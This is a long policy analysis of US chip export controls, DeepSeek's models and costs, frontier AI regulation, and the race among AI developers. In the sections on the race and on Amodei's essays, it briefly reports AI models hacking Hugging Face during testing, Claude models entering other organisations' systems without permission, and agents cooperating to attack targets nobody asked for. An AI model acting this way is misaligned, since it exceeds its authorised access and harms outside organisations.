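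## Export controls and the DeepSeek episode

A government can impose legal duties only on developers within its reach. To hold back developers in China, the United States has restricted the chips they can buy. The policy began in October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In January 2025, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek convinced many people that the policy had failed.

### The reasoning behind the controls

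The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology, announced the rules on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes two kinds of restriction. Exporters needed a licence to send China certain advanced computing chips, including some made outside the United States, or anything destined for a supercomputer there. BIS also restricted the equipment and American expertise that Chinese factories would need to make advanced chips themselves.

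BIS gave mainly military reasons for the rules, such as weapons development and battlefield planning, and mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. Covington's *US imposes additional export controls restrictions on advanced computing* (2022) connects the rules to a speech three weeks earlier by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser. Sullivan argued that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, instead of staying only a couple of generations ahead.

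As an argument about who will lead in AI, the policy has three premises:

1. Compute decides who leads.
2. The best AI chips come from a few suppliers that the United States and its allies can control.
3. Denying China those chips therefore keeps its developers behind.

The third premise also assumes that Chinese developers cannot get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or making good ones at home.

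### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, a network divided into many parts, only a few of which process any given token. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training time on Nvidia's H800 chips and calculates the cost by assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

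| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total leaves out earlier research and the trial runs that DeepSeek used to choose the design, methods and data. It also seems to exclude the cost of building the R1-series model whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* points out that DeepSeek did not rent the servers, so the total is not an amount that anyone paid.

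V3's pretraining compute follows from the rule of six. Only the 37 billion active parameters count, because the others do no arithmetic on that token:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This amount of training compute is a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. It is also slightly less than the estimate for Falcon 180B, a 2023 model.

The reported hours are plausible. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by 2,664,000 hours gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, close to the useful speed assumed earlier for an H100. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates a similar total, 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, from general scaling formulas and concludes that DeepSeek's design still follows the earlier scaling laws. Neither check can confirm how many tokens DeepSeek used, because outsiders cannot count them.

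R1 added large-scale reinforcement learning to V3 and came close to OpenAI's o1. It attracted far more attention than V3 had, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from that month, Amodei called the fall "baffling" and considered V3 the more impressive achievement. He argued that reasoning training was so new that small sums still produced large gains, so several companies could have produced something like R1 from a strong pretrained model.

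Amodei also rejected the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips worth about $1 billion, roughly 180 times the advertised cost of V3. The 2,048 chips used to train V3 would have been 4% of that stock.

### Whether DeepSeek proved the controls a failure

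Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after Nvidia's fall, suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use scarce compute more efficiently. V3 offers some support for this. V3's H800 chips were a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China, with slower links between chips to stay within the 2022 limits. DeepSeek put a lot of work into hiding the delays in communication between chips, and reported almost eliminating them.

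RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that American companies also constantly look for ways to save compute, even without an embargo to push them. The controls probably influenced which savings DeepSeek looked for. They would have sped China up overall only if the extra ingenuity outweighed the loss of chips, and a company that had learned to save compute could still have done more with more of it.

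The timing also weakens the argument that the controls failed. BIS allowed exports of the H800 until October 2023, and Amodei thought DeepSeek's H800s had probably shipped before then. He estimated that American AI companies had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and expected the gap to grow with the next generation of data centres. V3 is therefore weak evidence of what a Chinese developer can do after years without new American chips.

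Amodei's other main argument was that V3's low cost followed an existing trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, so an equally good model should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a twofold difference in compute, which raises the expected saving to six- to eightfold. If Sonnet cost $30 million, it cost 5.4 times as much as V3. Epoch AI estimated a slower, threefold yearly fall, which gives an expected saving of about five- to sixfold, so V3 fits the trend under either estimate.

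Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he had called for tighter controls a few weeks earlier. Only Anthropic knew what Sonnet cost, and nobody can check his judgement that V3 was worse by a factor of two. Still, his arithmetic holds for most plausible values, and V3's compute was not unusual by the independent scaling calculation.

### Copying and the shortage of chips

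Reports at the time alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the output of Western models, a practice called distillation. Amodei took no position on the allegations. The V3 report describes distillation only from DeepSeek's own R1 series, and found that it notably improved V3's reasoning.

Distillation also needs very little compute. Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 2,000 tokens each from a rival's model with 100 billion active parameters. Generating them takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, around 0.01% of V3's training compute, and happens on the rival's chips.

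Copying can't explain V3's low training cost, which depended on the number of active parameters, the number of tokens and the engineering. It might explain part of how close V3 came to American models, but the public evidence does not show how much. Even if copying explains much of it, the leaders' compute still produced the abilities in the first place, which is consistent with the first premise. It would weaken the third premise more, since a ban on chip sales does not stop a follower from learning from the leader's answers.

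DeepSeek's statements support the first premise. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to less total training compute. These statements are more credible because a company gains little by telling customers about such a weakness.

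DeepSeek's later fundraising also suggests that frontier AI remained expensive. TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* reported in November 2026 that the company's second funding round, led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15 billion. Amodei had predicted that companies would spend any savings on training better models.

### How many chips the controls need to stop

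Amodei's case for the controls was mostly about the future. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could not get that many, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such AI for a time, and could perhaps use it to extend their lead. He didn't think the controls were ever meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He thought China might hide $1 billion of purchases but was unlikely to be able to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

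Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which makes this distinction harder to rely on. By the estimates used earlier, 50,000 chips as fast as the H100 could finish a run of that size in about two months. DeepSeek reportedly had roughly that many chips in early 2025, though some were slower than the H100.

A training run needs far fewer chips than the research behind it. Amodei wrote that companies use the rest of their chips to develop ideas, and sometimes to train larger models that need more work or another attempt. Export controls might therefore slow the discovery of methods for the next model even if they cannot prevent one good model, especially if AI takes over research and compute for experiments becomes the limit.

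### The H20 and H200 decisions

After BIS banned the H800, Nvidia sold China the H20, which is worse for training but better for running a finished model. The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025, which stopped sales, then said in July that it would grant the licences. By then, the distinction between chips for training models and chips for running them had become less useful, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, so a chip that is good at running models also helps train them.

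The H200, a much stronger chip, followed a similar course. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), President Trump decided to allow sales to approved customers after meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, and officials began reviewing applications one by one in January 2026. A 25% tariff applied when the chips passed through the United States on their way to China. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

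The chips still arrived slowly. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described July deliveries as negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips in August, but most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. In November it said it was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

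By then Beijing was also keeping the chips out, to make China less dependent on American technology. AsiaOne relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At the useful speed assumed earlier, that many chips working together could repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek's largest 2026 model in half a day. China's shortage of compute in late 2026 was therefore partly the result of its own government's choice, not just the American controls.

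Beijing's choice makes more sense if Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can fill the gap. In early 2025 RAND said DeepSeek relied on Nvidia because Chinese chips were fewer, lower in quality, and supported by weaker software. That June, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. The stock in Hong Kong is three times as large, and each H200 is more powerful than Huawei's chips were then.

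Huawei's output has probably grown since, but public figures for its capacity are scarce. James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market, but this is limited evidence of growth because the US and Chinese governments had kept out most of the competition.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Nvidia long denied that smugglers were taking its advanced chips to China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed this was happening. It was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

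Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

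The testimony establishes that chips leaked, but not how many. Amodei's figures for DeepSeek imply a price of $20,000 per chip, so a million chips would cost $20 billion. Buying that many would be much harder to hide than buying a few thousand servers. Someone who thinks the controls only need to stop the largest projects can therefore accept Huang's admission and still support the controls. The admission does more damage to the case for the controls if 50,000 chips are enough to train a strong model.

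The controls mainly restricted where chips could go, so Chinese companies could also get around them without smuggling, by using chips in other countries over the internet. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, lists this remote use among lawmakers' concerns, along with purchases through intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

BIS (2026) responded with a rule on remote access, issued in November and effective from 19 November 2026, more than four years after the original controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,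 though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

### How far behind Chinese models are

DeepSeek released its next large model, V4-Pro, in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that it has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, its pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so even a little later training could take it over the EU's threshold. V4-Pro's pretraining used about three times as much compute as that of V3, which came out sixteen months earlier. Fourfold annual growth would have produced a more than sixfold increase over that period, and the shortfall fits Liang's complaint about chips.

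DeepSeek judged from its own tests that V4 was three to six months behind the best models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, put the gap at about eight months. CAISI (2026) found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests:

| Test | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% |
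| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 100% |
| PortBench (moving software between programming languages) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |

V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in science and mathematics but was far behind on harder software and hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher on CAISI's combined scale, where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. It would therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 had a 50% chance of solving. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, which could raise doubts about its impartiality, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some of the tests private.

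In January 2025, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's V3 was seven to ten months behind US models, so the lag in months has hardly changed. An eight-month lag now represents more progress, though, because the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising almost twice as fast as before.

DeepSeek has kept making its models more efficient. The base model of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), released in September, performs about as well as V4-Pro's while using 8 or 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. According to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), the company also reported that the finished model outscored the American models GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 on some tests. CAISI's experience with V4 is a reason to wait for outside results before concluding that the gap has closed.

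DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Chip controls may delay such a model but cannot limit its use once it is released. The US and Chinese governments have both begun to regulate models directly. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that a US order in October 2026 restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. China's commerce ministry proposed that developers get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, with open-source models approved automatically.

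### What a shortage of chips can achieve

If ability depends on effective compute, a shortage of chips becomes a delay. When effective compute grows by a factor G each year, a developer that knows the same methods but has k times less compute falls behind by this many years:

ln(k) / ln(G)

The table uses the twelvefold growth that Forethought estimated for the early 2020s, then doubles the growth rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic's recent progress.

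| Compute disadvantage | Lag at the older pace | Lag at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 2 months |
| 5 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 6 months |
| 100 times | 22 months | 11 months |

At the older pace, an eight-month lag corresponds to a fivefold disadvantage in compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most about ten times V4-Pro's pretraining compute, so the formula predicts that V4-Pro would lag them by up to 11 months, slightly more than CAISI found. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, it predicts a lag of 22 months. If GPT-5.5 was that large, better methods or copying must have closed much of the gap.

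DeepSeek's success undermined the strong form of the first premise, that a developer with much less compute can't come close to the frontier. A weaker form still stands, that more compute keeps a developer ahead by months but not by many years. An eight-month lead could matter a great deal if AI research accelerates as fast as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect, but it would matter much less if new abilities took several years to be put to military or economic use.

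The episode did not weaken the second premise, since DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's chips. Huawei could still undermine it, and Beijing is helping Chinese chipmakers by refusing Nvidia's H200, which would compete with their chips.

V3 was not a test of the third premise, because DeepSeek could buy its chips legally. Later evidence has weakened that premise more than V3 did. Chinese developers could buy the H20 for much of the period since, rent better chips abroad until November 2026 and, as Huang now accepts, obtain smuggled ones. Nobody has yet seen how a Chinese developer would fare with all those routes closed at once.

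## Frontier developers and the race between them

Few companies can afford to train frontier AI models, and export controls are meant to keep Chinese companies from joining them. Most policy on catastrophic AI risk concerns these few developers, on the theory that the worst dangers can be controlled by governing the largest training runs. The developers also compete with each other, and people who promoted the scaling hypothesis, some because they feared advanced AI, may have sped up that competition.

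### Why policy narrowed to a few companies

The theory depends on the claim that compute determines which models are most capable. If it does, new dangers should appear first in the largest training runs, and if very few companies can pay for those runs, a regulator has only those few to watch. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the number at five to ten worldwide. He also compares AI with nuclear technology, where each of the sensitive goods that exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

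GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030, to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a run that size would cost about $280 billion. To reach it by 2030, the largest run has to grow about 3.7-fold every year from GPT-4's release in 2023, which would put it at 10^27 FLOP in 2026. That matches Sacks's figure for leading models and the outside estimate for Mythos Preview.

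However, a company no longer needs a run of that size to come close to the frontier. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which would cost under $139 million at the same prices. Research and failed attempts add a great deal to that cost, but more than ten companies could afford it. Belfield had foreseen this problem, and wrote that the proposals would be "much less motivating" if scaling laws failed or algorithms improved significantly.

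Policymakers had met the same idea a year earlier in Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), whose 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and AI companies. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. They suggested using a very large amount of training compute as a first filter, and gave a figure of 10^26 FLOP, which probably exceeded every training run to date. That October, Biden's executive order used the same figure.

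Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to register large projects and meet safety standards, and thought governments might eventually require licences. One proposed standard would cap the compute used to train a new model at some multiple of that used for the largest model known to be safe, after adjusting for better algorithms. If the safe model used 10^26 FLOP and the limit were fourfold, a company whose methods had since become twice as efficient could use only 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is equivalent to 4 × 10^26 FLOP with the older methods.

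The high cost of frontier models made the plan politically easier. In a summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected these models to need at least hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, so the rules would affect a "handful of well-resourced companies" and leave other developers almost untouched. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also thought a compute-based rule was appealing for competition because it would exempt smaller developers. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment still counted only five to ten American firms producing such systems.

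Some of the paper's 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could have gained if licences kept rivals out. The summary calls suspicion on this point "healthy", and the paper lists regulatory capture and the centralisation of power among its risks. Sara Hooker, one of the authors, published her case against compute thresholds the following year. The paper also left open whether frontier models would continue to need so many resources. If millions of people could build one, the paper said, governments might have to put more effort into regulating how people use AI and defending against misuse.

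### The companies' own rules

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023, the month the paper appeared. Only companies that developed frontier models could join its four founders, and Amazon and Meta did so in 2024. Members could share safety research and agree on good practice through the Forum, but it had no power to punish them.

Between September 2023 and May 2024, three AI companies published safety policies that named dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require. A company that tested only finished models might train one past a dangerous level before testing it, so the policies tied the timing of tests to growth in effective compute. The table converts each testing interval into months, both at the twelvefold yearly growth estimated for the early 2020s and at twice that pace.

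| Policy | Test again when effective compute has grown | Wait at the older pace | Wait at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | 3 months | 7 weeks |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 7 months | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 9 months | 4 months |

This schedule suits gains from pretraining better than gains from reinforcement learning, because nobody has a reliable way to convert a better set of practice tasks into effective compute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had partly allowed for this by also planning tests every three months to catch gains from later training.

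In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish such policies. Each would state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The group was already larger than Belfield's five to ten. It included Samsung, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, but not DeepSeek, which released V3 seven months later.

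### How long dangerous abilities stay at the top

The obvious objection to watching a few companies is that others catch up. Anderljung and colleagues made it themselves, under the name of the proliferation problem. Running a model costs far less than training it, so many more people can misuse a dangerous model than can build one. They collected examples of how fast AI had spread:

- Users posted the parameters of Meta's LLaMA online within a week of its announcement, although Meta had meant only approved researchers to have them.
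- Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, about three months after its release, by training LLaMA on another OpenAI model's answers.
- DeepMind had a model better than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.
- An open copy of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about two years.

Defenders of the narrow focus reply that the leading developers still build the first dangerous systems, even if others follow. Several events in 2026 support this view. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. But these companies have the most staff looking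 for such incidents, and a small developer that did no monitoring would not find any to disclose.

On this view, regulating the leaders gives people time to prepare before everyone else has the same ability. The US government estimated that Chinese open-weight models were about eight months behind the leaders. Eight months is useful when a model can find flaws in software, because engineers can repair many of the flaws before attackers have a similar model. It is much less useful when a model can help people make a biological weapon, because vaccines and better ventilation take years.

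The companies disagree about open models. Willison (2026) describes an open letter from the summer of 2026 that praised the tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign it. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, denying that it had ever sought a ban on open-weight models but calling for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". That demand makes sense only if trailing developers get much of their models' ability from the leaders' models.

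If followers rely on the leaders' work, rules for the leaders also affect companies outside the regulator's jurisdiction. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. Suppose the leader stops when a follower is eight months behind. The follower would catch up in eight months if it made all its progress independently, but would take 16 months if half its progress had come from the leader's work. Nobody has measured that share, so the argument is sound about the direction of the effect but gives no reliable estimate of its size.

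### Whether belief in scaling sped up the race

By choosing to publish scaling laws and demonstrate GPT-3, OpenAI may have led rivals to copy it, investors to pay for larger models, researchers to found new companies, and governments to treat AI as a contest between nations. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

After GPT-3, other laboratories probably copied OpenAI's choice of how much data to train on. Hoffmann and colleagues, who corrected the early advice to favour size over data, listed the large models that followed. Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, had 178 billion parameters and, like Gopher, was trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. Microsoft and Nvidia built a model with 530 billion parameters and trained it on 270 billion tokens. All these models had too little data for their size, and separate laboratories were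 unlikely to choose almost the same wrong number by chance.

The evidence that scaling laws drove investment is mixed. Ganguli and colleagues argued that the laws made large training runs less risky, but Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before the scaling-law paper came out.

Belief in scaling contributed to the creation of new companies. Anthropic's founders in 2021 included Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the scaling-law paper, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Amodei, another founder, had helped write both. He said in a 2023 interview that the group believed more compute would keep making models better and that scale alone would not make them safe. In Europe, Arthur Mensch, who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, also co-founded a company, Mistral AI, in 2023. These founders would probably have worked on large models anyway, but inside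 OpenAI and DeepMind, and the industry would have had fewer competitors.

National rivalry has the weakest link to scaling. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to stay ahead of China and expected the government to take charge of building superintelligence. In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The timing does not show that the essay prompted the recommendation. The rivalry also predates the essay. China set itself the goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the United States imposed its first chip controls before ChatGPT was released.

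Belief in scaling influenced the kind of race the commission wanted. It asked Congress for long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which is a sensible way to win only if compute, rather than ideas, decides who leads. Two months earlier, Belfield had started from the same premise but proposed that the United States and its allies train frontier models together with companies, under tight security, and eventually reach agreements with their adversaries. Belfield argued that a shared project could be safer and less hostile than one run by a single state. The claim about compute can therefore justify concentrating AI development, but it doesn't justify doing so in order to race.

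### What silence would have changed

Blaming the race on the publication of scaling laws requires showing that secrecy would have slowed it. The laws alone had little effect. In 2017 a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published power laws for the error of language and speech models as they grew, but the rush to scale came only after GPT-3 showed what larger models could do.

When a developer releases an AI model as a product, rivals can see what it can do. Anthropic finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and rivals hurried to respond, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most.

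These dates also put a rough limit on the harm. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. If it had published nothing about scale until ChatGPT, and nobody else had worked it out, rivals would have started about two and a half years later. Silence would probably have delayed them by much less, since Google was already building large conversational models in early 2020 and researchers at several laboratories were studying the effects of model size.

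People who wanted to warn the public also needed the evidence on scaling, because they could not explain why the next model might be dangerous without explaining why it should be more capable. Anderljung and colleagues attached an appendix on scaling laws to their case for regulation. But a warning does not require detailed training advice. The Chinchilla paper, by Hoffmann and colleagues, explained how to divide compute between model size and data, which any developer could use to train a better model on the same chips but governments had no use for. If one publication sped up the race without helping anyone prepare, the Chinchilla paper is a stronger candidate than the 2020 paper on scaling laws.

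Openness about scaling probably brought competition forward by months, perhaps by a year or more, mainly by helping rivals choose a direction and encouraging researchers to start companies. It is much less likely to have caused a race that would not otherwise have happened.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

By 2026 people inside the leading companies were using the expectation of rapid progress to argue for the ability to slow down. On 28 July they published a statement, Pacing the Frontier. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted these tools in case slowing down became necessary, and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

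The early signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, as Fortune (2026) reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays a count from the first evening:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers came from LinkedIn and include people who do no research, so the shares of researchers who signed could be much higher. Even so, half of the signatures came from the company whose chief executive was already the most willing to slow down, and none came from xAI.

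The AI Futures Project answered the letter with four ways to pace American companies, the first of which is a temporary pause. A second would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for improving models, compared with 64% at Larsen and Dean's illustrative company. Another would allow companies to automate research only with models that are at least nine months old.

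The fourth would limit each company's risk directly, and the group gives the example of a 1% chance of catastrophe per month. Under such a limit, the total risk would still depend on the number of frontier developers. If the risks are independent, three companies at the limit would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months, while ten would reach it in about five.

### Amodei's first essay and the White House accord

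Amodei had opposed earlier calls for a pause. In 2023, he writes, models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for his change of position. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in the attack on Hugging Face, a group of agents had cooperated to reach targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

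His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as those agreements could be verified.

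The government's response was far more modest. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump had adopted for AI. Mascellino lists four layers of control that companies should set up:

1. Monitor models during training and use, including for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons.
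2. Have an internal team check that the monitoring works.
3. Have an independent outsider check it as well.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this and make sure someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties, and none of its four layers slows development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The outside check improves on self-assessment if the auditor can publish bad news, but a voluntary agreement cannot guarantee that.

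Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. The accord is also a clear example of governing AI through a few companies, whose representatives could all fit at one table at the White House. But it did nothing about developers abroad. Within days, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), the president turned down calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

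### Leading the race in order to slow it

Amodei returned to the subject in his essay of 30 November, which also announced Anthropic's training delay. He describes the thinking behind the company as a "Race to the Top", in which one developer adopts good safety practices and market pressure makes the others follow. When people choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

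Amodei admits that this strategy works better for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. If even the best practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the second race does not justify the first. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still set an example, though a weaker one, which makes leading harder to justify. His strongest remaining argument is that other companies would build the same systems with less care if Anthropic fell behind, but outsiders cannot observe what would have happened without Anthropic.

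The November essay also asks for legislation. Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much different delays would achieve:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
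| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

In the same model, Anthropic's announced six-week delay in pretraining would push back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Progress in the model comes mainly from research, which continues during the delay. Delaying the largest training run would matter much more if the compute used for that run still determined the pace of progress.

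Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei concerns China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slower progress, and wants an immediate pause in AI research and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. An eight-month American lead is long enough for the waiting period Amodei proposes, but too short for the slowdown Lifland considers necessary unless Chinese developers slow down too.

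## Scaling as an argument for capital, energy and state support

While the leading developers discussed how to slow AI down, they were also raising money for more data centres and asking governments to help. Their argument has three steps:

1. More spending on compute makes AI better by a predictable amount, and the improvement is worth more than it costs.
2. If one company or country doesn't build the data centres, a rival will, and the rival will take the returns.
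3. Developers therefore need chips, electricity and permits now, and governments should help them get these.

OpenAI argued for capital, energy and state support in March 2025, after the White House asked for ideas for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He called the scaling laws behind this "incredibly precise". He also warned that hundreds of billions of dollars waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States was slow.

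Investors hear a similar argument about rival companies. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) says the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to competitors if this plan fails. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes going public as a race in which the first company gets an advantage in securing chips and data centres.

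### Why predictable loss does not mean predictable profit

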